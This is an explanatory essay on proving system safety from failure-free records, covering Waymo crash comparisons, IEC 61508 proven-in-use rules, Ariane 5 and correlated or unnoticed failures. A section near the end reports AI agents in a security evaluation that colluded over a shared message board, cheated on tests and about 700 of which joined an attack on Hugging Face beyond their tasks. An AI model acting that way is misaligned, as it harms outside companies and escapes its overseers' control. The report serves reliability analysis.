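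| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes are enough to support a conclusion because the 95% upper bound after three failures is 7.75 expected failures, which is 13% of the benchmark's 58. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction in serious-injury crashes is therefore at least 87%, at 95% confidence.

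When Waymo's crashes are compared with those of human drivers, the uncertainty comes from the small number of Waymo crashes, whether the human sample covers a city or the whole country. Waymo shows this in response to an objection people sometimes raise, that a few hundred million miles is a tiny sample next to the trillions that Americans drive each year. It takes an earlier result, 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, and recalculates the uncertainty for human samples of different sizes. Once the human sample exceeds 100 million miles, making it larger has almost no effect.

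The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, did its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash descriptions that self-driving companies had to send to the federal government and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 22% of the 736 public-road crashes from 2021 to 2024 with the automation switched on were serious enough to report by that standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no human driver. Those cars had covered about 50 million miles, over which human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 such crashes.

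Overall, Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human rate, and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The cars were 91% less likely to rear-end another vehicle and 40% less likely to be rear-ended. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but service there began only in 2024 and the sample was small. Waymo's newer data include 21 million miles in Austin, with 84% fewer injury crashes than the benchmark. This measure differs from the IIHS one, so it doesn't directly overturn the earlier result.

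The study matters mainly because outsiders did the sorting. The mileage still came from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Objections to the comparison with human drivers

With so many miles, chance can no longer plausibly explain the difference in injuries, but a biased comparison still could, because extra miles don't remove bias.

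The choice of benchmark has drawn the most criticism. Human drivers as a group include drunk, exhausted and distracted ones, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that this sets the bar too low. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving people actually do, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. This is a fair reason for Waymo's choice, but a passenger choosing between Waymo and a careful friend needs to know how Waymo compares with careful drivers. The closest available comparison is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment, and 92% fewer than all cars. The newer-car benchmark excludes old cars but not drunk drivers.

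Roads differ too, because Waymo's figures leave out freeways, where it has driven few miles, and its cities get hardly any snow. To make the comparison fair, Waymo uses data on human crashes from the same counties and types of road, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars spend the most time. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

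San Francisco is the clearest example of how much Waymo's results depend on the human benchmark. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles there and 0.56 in Phoenix. The human benchmark is 6.71 for San Francisco and 1.95 for Phoenix, so Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. The IIHS study, which counted all police-reportable crashes, found its smaller gap in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA suggests that this may reflect inconsistent police reporting. If San Francisco's true benchmark were as low as Phoenix's, Waymo would still show a reduction there, of about 66%.

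Human drivers fail to report about 32% of injury crashes to the police, while Waymo must report every crash with an alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury benchmark to account for the missing crashes. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. The IIHS researchers instead removed Waymo crashes that a person wouldn't have reported. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand will not be sustainable as fleets grow.

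A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the national rate of crashed vehicles per mile, since a fleet's record covers its own cars and its own miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Using the rate of crashes instead would make a fleet of average cars look more than 70% worse than average.

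Finally, a driverless car sometimes has nobody inside to injure, which must explain some of the reduction in injuries. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by the same 82%.

It would be hard to find a set of corrections that removes the whole difference in injury crashes. The exact percentages are less reliable, particularly for single cities.

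### Deaths are still too rare to judge

Waymo doesn't claim a reduction in deaths. It states that it has not driven enough miles to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and for that reason it doesn't report them separately. They are included in the category of serious injury or death, which comes to about three crashes in total. At most about three of the crashes in the comparison can therefore have been fatal. (The comparison excludes some events, such as crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car and cases for which the police report was unavailable.)

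At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, 271.3 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. If Waymo's cars had been involved in no deaths over that distance, a fleet of average human drivers would do at least as well just over 5% of the time. The figure would be 21% with one death and 66% with three. None of these records would establish whether Waymo's cars are safer than average human drivers. The national rate is also only a rough guide, since it includes motorways, country roads and motorcycles, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

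Waymo had recorded about 171 million miles in four cities through December 2025, and it added another 92 million in the same cities over the next six months. If the fleet keeps adding about 100 million miles every half-year, it will reach 580 million around the end of 2027. That will be enough if the cars' death rate is about 80% lower than human drivers'. If it is only 20% lower, the test still requires 11 billion miles, which would take more than 50 years at the same pace.

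Inferring the death rate from the injury rate avoids the wait for enough data on deaths, but it works only if the fleet's crashes have the same mix of severities as human ones. Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries for each death, so under that assumption a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes would be expected to have about 82% fewer deaths. Waymo argues that its crashes should be less severe than human ones, because its cars don't speed, drink or look at phones. Waymo also simulated its cars in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

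These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that human drivers cause, but they are weak evidence about deaths that only an automated car would cause, such as those from a perception error that occurs once in 200 million miles and is usually fatal. Such an error would add one or two crashes to the serious-injury count, which would be barely noticeable, but it alone could cause deaths at half the rate that human drivers do. Waymo gives a related reason for counting deaths and serious injuries together. If a technology caused deaths but few serious injuries, a count of serious injuries alone would make it look much safer than it was.

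### How well the RAND figures have held up

Kalra and Paddock's estimates in years are now much more outdated than their estimates in miles. The "500 years" figure depends on their assumed fleet of 100 cars, which would drive about 22 million miles a year. That fleet would have needed more than four years to cover the miles Waymo added in the first half of 2026.

In their defence, Kalra and Paddock stated the assumption of a 100-car fleet next to every such figure, and pointed out that this was larger than any known fleet in 2016. Their main claim was about proving safety *before* the public starts using the cars. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles do not refute that claim, because Waymo collected them on public roads, mostly as a taxi service. Passengers and other road users were exposed to whatever the risk was while the evidence accumulated. Kalra and Paddock had expected something like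 this, and recommended pilot schemes with rules that would change as results came in.

A second objection is that their calculation assumes no prior knowledge of the car's safety. By the time a company puts a car on the road without a driver, it has run simulations, track tests and supervised driving, and an assessor who gives this evidence some weight needs fewer miles without a failure afterwards. One recalculation that counts such evidence reduces the 275 million miles to 69 million. Kalra and Paddock would probably agree in principle, since their conclusion calls for these other kinds of evidence. Leaving them out made the result easy to check and avoided a dispute over how much weight to give a simulation. But their figures are the miles needed to prove safety by driving alone, and a regulator who treats them as the minimum for any kind of proof is misreading them.

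Some of their assumptions made the distances too short. They treated the human death rate as a known constant, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 as cars improved. If a fleet takes ten years to show that it is safer than today's drivers, human drivers may be just as safe by then because their cars will be safer.

*Driving to Safety* also mentions that a different policy question could need fewer miles. Suppose the public would accept self-driving cars that were no more than 20% worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact 20% better. The gap the test has to detect is then twice as wide, so it needs a quarter of the distance, or about 2.8 billion miles instead of 11 billion. The test needs less driving because it would show only that the cars are no more than 20% worse than human drivers.

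## When standards accept operating experience as evidence

Engineers building a safety system often want to use a part that is older than the rules they must follow. A temperature sensor or an operating system may have run for years in hundreds of plants without having been developed the way a safety standard prescribes. Several standards allow the part's operating history to make up for this if the history is long enough and the new use is similar enough to the old one.

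### Safety integrity levels and the two routes

Under IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), each safety function that electronic equipment performs, such as opening a relief valve when a chemical reactor overheats, receives its own safety integrity level (SIL). *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* points out that there is no SIL 0. Even the least critical safety function may fail no more than once in ten demands, or once in 100,000 hours if it runs continuously.

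Software takes on the SIL of the function it serves. Its developers have to use the methods that the standard recommends for that level, but they don't have to show that the software meets the corresponding failure rate. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call this an oddity, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has demonstrated the software's failure rate to an assessor.

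*The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a guide from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains the two main ways to comply. Under route 1S, the developer follows all the applicable requirements from the start. Route 2S, or *proven in use*, is for an item that wasn't developed to the standard but has a lot of operating experience. Such items are common, and Ladkin knows of one example, process-control software that is widely used in Europe. Without a second route, a plant owner would have to replace a part that has a long operating history with a new one that has the required documents but hasn't been used before.

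### The numbers in Annex D

Annex D of Part 7 gives the standard's figures for how much operating history is enough. The annex is "informative", so it is guidance rather than a requirement. Daniels and Tudor reproduce its table, which shows how much operation without a dangerous failure is needed for each level.

| SIL | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean demands, 95% | Clean demands, 99% | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours, 95% | Clean hours, 99% |
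|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 30 million | 46 million |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 300 million | 460 million |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

(Their copy has 460,000 hours for SIL 1 at 99%, which must be a misprint for 4.6 million.)

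Every figure in the 95% columns comes from applying the rule of three to the lowest failure rate in the band. For SIL 2 in continuous operation, that rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and dividing 3 by it gives 30 million hours. Analog Devices reaches the same figure using a chi-squared table. The entry for no failures at 95% confidence is 5.991, and half of that is 2.996, which the rule of three rounds to 3. The 99% columns use 4.6 instead of 3.

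Ladkin and Littlewood divide by the highest failure rate in each band, so the figures in their table are ten times smaller than Annex D's, from 300,000 hours for SIL 1 to 300 million for SIL 4. These are the fewest hours that can show that a component falls within its band or does better. Annex D is stricter by a whole level, since the 30 million clean hours it requires for SIL 2 would also show that a component meets the upper limit for SIL 3. Analog Devices suggests this could be justified because a component is only one part of a safety function, alongside other sensors, computers and valves, so a designer might allow it a tenth of the function's failures. The company also describes an argument for requiring fewer hours. If a designer has worked out that the function needs a rate of 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, it seems reasonable to use that number, which reduces the requirement from 30 million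 hours to less than 6 million.

Both versions require large amounts of operating experience. Under Annex D, SIL 1 in continuous operation takes about 340 units running for a year without a dangerous failure, and SIL 4 takes about 340,000. Long service in a few places falls far short of these amounts. In *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW* (Loebl, 2013), an engineer who had reviewed a claim based on long service for the American nuclear regulator describes a company that wanted to put software into new power reactors because the software had run for four or five decades with no failures. One installation running for 50 years accumulates about 438,000 hours, a seventh of what Annex D requires for SIL 1. Ten such installations would reach SIL 1 but not SIL 2.

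### What has to be true of the hours

A supplier can reach the number of hours in the table and still have no valid claim, because the calculation assumes that the hours belong to one unchanged item in one kind of use, and that somebody would have noticed any failure.

An updated program counts as a different item from the one that built up the operating record. Daniels and Tudor say that testers must start counting again after any change to the software unless they can justify keeping the earlier data, and that the hardware must also stay the same. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture*, a textbook chapter, says that even 500,000 hours are hard to accumulate under this condition, because the software can't be updated during that time.

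The number of operating hours is often a guess. Manufacturers know how many units they have shipped, but some units sit in storage as spares and others run for only part of the day. Suppose a company sold 10,000 controllers a year ago and assumes they have all run continuously since. It would count 88 million hours, far more than SIL 2 needs. If half the controllers are still in storage and the rest run eight hours a day, the true figure is 15 million, half of what SIL 2 needs.

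Some failures are also never recorded. Analog Devices mentions backup systems that hide failures, users who don't report minor ones, and software faults that disappear before anyone can reproduce them. People are used to restarting a frozen device and thinking no more about it. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect detection, with no missed failures and no false alarms, because a single missed failure can invalidate a claim based on zero failures.

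The hardest condition concerns the operating profile. Part 2 of the standard requires an impact analysis of any difference between the old and new operating environments (clause 7.4.10.3), but gives no guidance on which differences matter. *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013) criticizes Part 3, on software, for accepting a new use that is only "sufficiently similar" to the old one. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the distribution of inputs must be identical.

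They defend this with the example of software that has a maintenance mode. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software doesn't perform its safety function until the mode is off again. The supplier knows the combination and leaves maintenance sessions out of the operating history, which seems sensible. A customer then installs the software in a plant that occasionally produces this combination. The new operating profile differs from the old one only at that point, but the software regularly fails. A slightly higher load on a mechanical part usually means slightly more wear, but software has sharp branching points, so a small change in its inputs can produce completely different behaviour.

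Ladkin's paper on proven-in-use claims describes an invented temperature sensor that has run for half a million hours without a failure. In the existing plants, the sensor normally works at about 100°C. When something goes wrong in a plant, the temperature briefly rises to 500°C, then the operators shut the plant down and the sensor restarts. A new customer's plant reaches those extremes for a few hours every day. The sensor's specification allows for this, so an assessor finds the two uses sufficiently similar. The supplier has also had to change some supporting chips, and the new ones report more errors at high temperatures. When four errors arrive at once for the third time, the space reserved for logging them overflows and the software crashes. In the old plants, a shutdown always cleared the log before it could overflow. The sensor now fails dangerously about every two weeks, roughly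 300 times as often as SIL 1 permits.

The example is contrived, because the chip change and the harsher environment coincide, but each step is ordinary engineering. It also shows why the conditions are hard to check one at a time. The logger failed, so the supplier's evidence that there had been no failures depended on the faulty component.

Sometimes even the developers don't know about the relevant difference. Ladkin and Littlewood report an assessment in which the developer assured the assessors that the software made no use of GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. A long operating record from places with good GPS reception would have contained no sign of the problem.

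### An operating system with 100 million clean hours

Ladkin and Littlewood describe a common case in which a client brings an assessor a real-time operating system, which is designed to respond within fixed time limits. The client wants to use it for a continuous SIL 3 function and has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which that function never failed. By Ladkin and Littlewood's figures, SIL 3 requires only 30 million hours at 95% confidence, so the client seems to have about three times the required amount. Under Annex D's own table, which requires 300 million hours, the record is too short whatever the operating conditions were. With no failures in about 100 million hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is well inside the SIL 3 band but not below it.

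The more serious problem is that the Poisson model requires independent trials, and those hours aren't independent, because an operating system keeps a great deal of information in memory from one hour to the next. The natural place to divide its operation is at a restart, so that one trial runs from start-up to shut-down. The input to that trial is everything the system received in between, including the order and timing.

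Counting runs instead of hours doesn't by itself weaken the bound. If each run lasts 1,000 hours, the client has 100,000 failure-free runs. The rule of three then gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ failures per run, which is still 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour as long as future runs are equally long. It is harder to show that the next plant will supply the same kind of runs. The recorded input sequences are a minute fraction of the possible ones, and each has almost certainly occurred only once, so the client has no repeated cases from which to estimate how common each one is.

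Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that exactly the recorded sequences would have to occur again in the new use, which is a stricter condition than the mathematics requires. In the urn model, the next draws have to come from the same urn, but they needn't repeat the balls already drawn. Their practical objection still holds, because a client who can't describe the old distribution can't show that the new one matches it. The client can instead offer an engineering argument that the two plants use the operating system in the same way, but then the claim depends much more on the quality of that argument than on the 100 million hours.

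Restarting a system may not clear its earlier state. Part of the Linux kernel's memory keeps its old contents at startup because the random-number generator uses them as a source of unpredictability. According to one story, someone tidied this up by setting the memory to zero, and important kernel functions stopped working. Successive runs are therefore not strictly independent, although *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015), which gives the same example, notes that there are plausible ways around the problem.

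Another argument in the same paper is less convincing. Ladkin imagines a system a few microseconds before an inevitable failure and compares it with one that has just started. Their chances of failure obviously differ, so he says the constant-rate model doesn't fit. But the model describes the chance of failure for someone who knows only that the system is still running, and Ladkin's observer also knows that a failure is imminent. He concedes that there is probably a way around a simple counterexample of this kind.

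He concludes overall that proving the operating system's reliability in this way is "close to infeasible". Yet Annex D recommends its approach as "particularly appropriate" for qualifying operating systems. A better candidate would be a function that finishes quickly and returns to a known state. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software that shuts a process down if the temperature rises too fast. The software has to store recent temperatures to calculate the rise, but this calculation can be separated from the decision to shut down. The decision depends only on the calculated rise and keeps nothing from one occasion to the next, so a history of those decisions can fit the urn model. Ladkin and Littlewood extend the argument to software that resets itself at fixed intervals by treating all the inputs in one cycle as a single input.

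### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance system used software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4. Investigators traced the loss to a calculation connected with the rocket's horizontal speed. The software had to store the result as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 followed a different path from Ariane 4 and built up horizontal speed much faster, so the result was too big.

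The backup unit ran the same software and failed in the same way. The calculation had no purpose on Ariane 5 after liftoff. It helped align the guidance system before launch, and on Ariane 4 engineers had let it continue into the flight so that they could restart an interrupted countdown quickly.

This is an unusually clean test of the profile condition for a proven-in-use claim. The same software did the same job in the same family of rockets, and an assessor could easily have called the new use "sufficiently similar". No number of further Ariane 4 flights would have helped, because they would all have stayed within the range that the software could handle. An impact analysis comparing the two rockets' speeds with the limits in the code would have helped, as would a test on a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, which nobody ran before the launch.

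Daniels and Tudor cite Ariane 5 as proof that a small change in profile can have catastrophic effects. But the change was large in the variable that mattered, the rocket's horizontal speed. As with the leap day, it was hard to know in advance what to check.

### Cars and aircraft

The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, has its own proven-in-use clause in Part 8. Analog Devices gives its formula, which is

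required hours = (target average time to failure) × χ²/2,

where χ² comes from the chi-squared table and depends on the confidence level and the number of failures seen. ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, and for a clean record this replaces the 3 in the rule of three with 1.2. Showing a failure rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes 12 million hours, against 30 million under IEC 61508. The price is a weaker test. A component that fails at exactly the limiting rate has a 30% chance of producing the required clean record, compared with 5% at the higher confidence level. One observed failure would roughly double the requirement, to 24 million hours.

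The two standards also use the calculation for different purposes. ISO 26262 applies it to all failures, whether they came from wear or a design fault. IEC 61508 uses it to support the claim that design faults are rare enough, which is harder to defend because whether a design fault causes a failure depends heavily on the profile.

Failure rates for software are less trusted in aviation. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, warns that developing a program to one of its levels doesn't establish the program's failure rate. Daniels and Tudor also quote its statement that methods for predicting software reliability did not produce "results in which confidence can be placed". Applicants can still offer a program's "product service history" as evidence, and there is pressure to make more use of it. In 2021, a joint committee of the American and European bodies that publish the standard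 was working on guidance for off-the-shelf software, open-source software and service history. Daniels and Tudor think relying more on service history is a mistake when the software keeps information from one run to the next, and prefer mathematical proof that a program meets its specification.

Their defence of DO-178C nevertheless relies on an operating record. They say its methods have proved sufficient over nearly 30 years of service, in which no airliner carrying passengers has been destroyed because software developed this way failed to meet its requirements. A fleet of 27,000 jets, the number they give for 2021, would fly about 81 million hours a year if each jet flew 3,000. Ten years without such a loss at that fleet size would put the upper bound at about four losses per billion flight hours, for all the software on an aircraft together. This is good evidence for a way of developing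 software, but it can't show that any particular new program is as good as the ones before it.

The record is clean partly because it excludes accidents in which the software met its requirements but the requirements were unsafe. Daniels and Tudor list such accidents, including the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, but exclude them because their subject is whether programmers implemented the requirements correctly. A passenger would count any crash to which the software contributed as a failure, and under that definition the record isn't clean.

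### Whether to keep the software criteria

Some critics of the proven-in-use rules help to write IEC 61508. Ladkin (2013) reported in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a message to other safety engineers, that the German national committee considered the criteria for software inappropriate, and that many others who maintained the standard were dissatisfied with them in some way. Most participants in the discussion found it implausible that companies would have enough data of the right quality, even for SIL 2.

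The critics wanted stricter rules but didn't propose abolishing the route. At a meeting in Frankfurt in April 2013, the chair asked the German members to draft replacement conditions. They finished about three pages in July, according to a message from Ladkin that Loebl reproduces. The draft was meant to state when one can draw conclusions about future behaviour from past behaviour with a given confidence.

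There is a reasonable case for keeping a route of this kind. Ladkin points out in his message that operating data will eventually exist for any widely used software, and people will treat it as evidence whether or not a standard tells them how. Some software can also meet the conditions, including protection functions that reset after each use. And relying only on prescribed development methods has its own weakness, which Ladkin illustrates with his imaginary sensor. After fixing it, the supplier collects another half a million failure-free hours in the harsher environment and honestly tells a SIL 2 customer that this isn't enough. The customer goes to a competitor who has followed the prescribed methods but has much less operating data, and the assessor correctly approves the competitor's product. Abolishing proven in use would leave that product on the market without adding any evidence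 about its failure rate.

The main criticism of the 2010 criteria is that they are too easy to misuse. Annex D warns that only people competent in statistics should use it. But Ladkin and Littlewood say that it contains much less than a basic statistics course, and assessors have told Ladkin about a sizeable number of developers who simply want to insert their hours and read off a SIL. The textbook chapter on Littlewood and Rushby's work calls the guidance "all but inapplicable in most cases for software". Both criticisms seem right, and they call for different remedies. Better explanations would help an engineer who doesn't know the conditions, but a supplier who updates its software every few months would still lack the data.

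The chapter describes a way to reduce the amount of data needed. A complicated main channel runs the system, and a second channel, simple enough that it may contain no faults, brings the system to a safe state if the main one fails. Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed that the chance of both failing on a demand is at most the main channel's failure probability times the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. If each is one in a thousand, the product is one in a million. The chapter adds 10⁻⁵ for causes that could disable both channels together, for a total of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Proving that figure directly would take about 270,000 failure-free demands, while 3,000 are enough to support the claim for the main channel. The saving depends on the simple channel's figure of one in a thousand, which comes from the assessor's judgement rather than from counting failures.

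IEC (2016) published a technical specification with requirements for claiming that existing software is proven in use, but it applied only to safety integrity levels (SIL) 1 and 2. BSI's *PD IEC/TS 61508-3-1*, the British edition, clarifies that the claim is about a function as the requirements describe it, not a routine in a programming language.

The next edition of IEC 61508 keeps the route and widens it. According to IEC (2026), the new Part 3 incorporates the 2016 specification and extends it to systematic capability levels SC 3 and SC 4, which express confidence that an item is sufficiently free of design faults for use at SIL 3 and SIL 4. IEC (2026) also lists a revised Annex D in Part 7, with new wording, explanations and examples. If the numbers in the annex stay the same, a claim at the highest level that relies on operating hours alone will still need 3 billion hours.

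National committees voted on a draft of Part 3 of IEC 61508 between February and May 2025 (IEC, 2025). As of October 2026, the second edition, published in 2010, is still current. Voting on the third edition is due to close on 13 November, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

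## Dependent trials and unnoticed failures

The rule of three holds only if the trials are independent and somebody notices every failure. If either assumption is wrong, the true upper bound is higher than 3/n, and nothing in a record with no failures would reveal the mistake.

### What a cluster of trials is worth

Suppose a developer runs k copies of an AI agent (a program that carries out computer tasks on its own) side by side in the same conditions, and each copy has a small probability p of failing. Whatever makes one copy fail will therefore often make others fail too. Statisticians call such a group of trials a cluster and measure the dependence by the correlation r between any two of them. The trials are independent if r = 0, and they all fail or all succeed if r = 1.

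When failures are rare, r is close to the chance that a second trial fails given that the first one did. A failed trial therefore brings (k − 1)r others with it on average, and failures arrive in batches of about 1 + (k − 1)r. The cluster still has kp expected failures. But if they come in batches of that size, the chance of seeing any failure at all is only kp / (1 + (k − 1)r), where a single trial has a chance of p. For the purposes of a clean record, the cluster is worth

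k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent trials, which is its *effective sample size*. With 1,200 trials and r = 0.5, this is 1,200/600.5, or about two.

| Correlation r | Independent trials that a cluster of 1,200 is worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 |
| 0.001 | 546 |
| 0.01 | 92 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |

A cluster of any size provides no more evidence than 1/r independent trials, so a developer who wants more evidence needs more clusters. A thousand separate clusters of 1,200 agents make 1.2 million trials. If all those trials were independent, a record with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2.5 in a million. At r = 0.5, they provide as much evidence as about 2,000 independent trials, and the bound is 1.5 in a thousand.

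The formula is cautious because it assumes that all batches are the same size. Suppose instead that half of all failures are isolated and the other half strike all 1,200 agents at once. The correlation is again 0.5, but isolated failures would soon appear in the record, so a cluster without any failures provides as much evidence as about 600 independent trials instead of two. An assessor needs to know how failures would group together as well as how strongly they are correlated. She can't learn either from a record with no failures, so she has to rely on lesser incidents or on knowledge of how the system works.

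Trials that run the same software can still be independent, just as draws from the same urn can be if someone stirs between them. Two copies of a model that do unrelated work for unrelated users are nearly independent. Copies that share a situation and read each other's messages are more dependent, like a handful of balls scooped from one corner of the urn.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of computer-security tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the research organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 of them had posted over 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of these agents then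 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

If no agent had started the attack, an assessor could have counted 1,200 trials without an attack and put its probability below 0.25% per agent. But once the attack was under way, most of the agents on the board joined it, including over 90% of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours beforehand. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group's wider effort to cheat on the tests.

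For any agent that joined, 58% of the others on the board joined too. Using this figure for r makes the 1,200 agents worth 1.7 independent trials. One incident isn't enough to estimate r properly, and the figure doesn't apply to the many agents that never used the board. But any r low enough to make these agents worth hundreds of trials would be hard to defend, because they had similar tasks and were reading the same messages, and most of the activity came from a single model. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, attributes only about 5% of that activity to the other model he names, GPT-5.6 Sol.

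Counting 700 separate failures would be as wrong as counting 1,200 separate successes. It would imply that an agent of this kind has a 58% chance of attacking a company, but the event was closer to one failure involving 700 agents.

### When doubt about independence changes the conclusion

An assessor often can't say whether runs are correlated, or how strongly. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out how much this uncertainty matters. It considers a sequence of runs in which the probability of failure is x overall and λ if the previous run failed. The runs are independent if λ = x. If λ is larger than x, failures come in bursts, as they might when a self-driving car enters conditions that it handles badly and stays in them.

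The chance of n runs without a failure in this model is

(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

For small x, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability x after n clean runs is about 3/(n(1 − λ)), where λ is the probability that a failure is followed immediately by another. If half of all failures are followed immediately by another, the assessor needs a record twice as long as the rule of three suggests, and if 99% are, it must be 100 times as long. At λ = 1, the chance of a clean record is 1 − x for any n, so clean runs after the first add no evidence.

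A known λ below 1 is therefore manageable. When λ is unknown, Salako and Zhao use conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which takes the least favourable prior that fits the assessor's stated beliefs. In one example, the assessor is 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 demands, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. If she is certain that the tests are independent, her confidence in the claim rises towards 100% as failure-free tests accumulate. If she gives positive correlation any probability, her confidence rises at first but eventually falls towards zero.

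This happens because a longer clean run is less likely if the tests are independent, but equally likely if their results are perfectly correlated. A system that fails once in 100,000 demands is very unlikely to pass ten million independent tests. If the results were perfectly correlated, a system with an unacceptable failure probability of just over one in 10,000 would pass them all 99.99% of the time. So the longer the clean run, the more it favours an unacceptable system with correlated results over an acceptable one with independent results.

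Even slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the upper bound on the probability of failure. After 100,000 tests without a failure, the 99% upper bound is 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ for an assessor who is certain that the tests are independent. If the assessor instead gives a 0.35% probability that the tests are positively correlated, the bound is 0.1, about 2,000 times higher.

Such a small doubt matters because a 99% claim allows only 1% doubt in total. Suppose the assessor starts 70% confident that the system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. A system exactly at that limit has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests, so the weight of this belief shrinks from 0.70 to 0.26. The doubt about correlation hardly shrinks, and at 0.0035 it is more than 1% of 0.26. A doubt of 0.1% would be only 0.4% of 0.26, and the same formula would then give a bound of about 5.2 × 10⁻⁵, almost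 the same as with no doubt. Correlation changes the conclusion when the assessor's probability for it is comparable to the error her claim allows.

If a system is simple enough to be perfect, as some reactor protection software might be, clean tests never reduce confidence in it, because a perfect system passes any number of tests. But if the assessor is 70% confident that the software has no faults and gives positive correlation a probability of 10%, no amount of testing can raise her confidence above about 87.5%. To reach 95%, she must give positive correlation a probability below 3.7%.

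A few failures can make an operating record better evidence of reliability. In a self-driving car example, a record with no failures eventually undermines confidence, while one with a few isolated failures eventually supports it. A mixture of failures and successes rules out perfect correlation, because a perfectly correlated system would always fail or always succeed. However, each failure greatly increases the distance the fleet must drive, and consecutive failures increase it further.

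Taken literally, the worst case is strange, because a perfectly correlated system that has passed its first test will never fail afterwards, so an operator can safely keep it running. Salako and Zhao suggest more realistic explanations, such as tests that happened to be easy or a faulty procedure for deciding which tests the system passed. Either could produce a long clean run that ends when the system enters service. The model also lets each run depend only on the one before, which poorly describes hundreds of agents reading one message board. It is still useful because it shows that more clean tests cannot settle a doubt about whether the tests would ever have shown a failure. Settling that doubt takes another kind of evidence, such as a check on how the tests were chosen.

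### Failures that nobody notices

If each failure has a probability d of being noticed, independently of the others, a trial produces a noticed failure with probability pd. The chance of n trials with none is (1 − pd)ⁿ, and setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

p ≈ 3/(nd).

With three million trials and perfect detection, the bound is one in a million. If people notice half of the failures, it is two in a million, and if they notice 1%, it is one in 10,000.

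We can't estimate d from the record alone, because p and d appear in the formula only as a product. A system that fails once in a million trials under perfect monitoring has the same chance of a clean record as one that fails once in a thousand trials when people notice only one failure in a thousand. More trials don't help distinguish them.

Ladkin's demand for perfect detection is stricter than is mathematically necessary, since an assessor who knows that the detection probability d is at least 0.5 can double the bound. But the demand is sensible when nobody has measured d, because the record then gives no bound at all.

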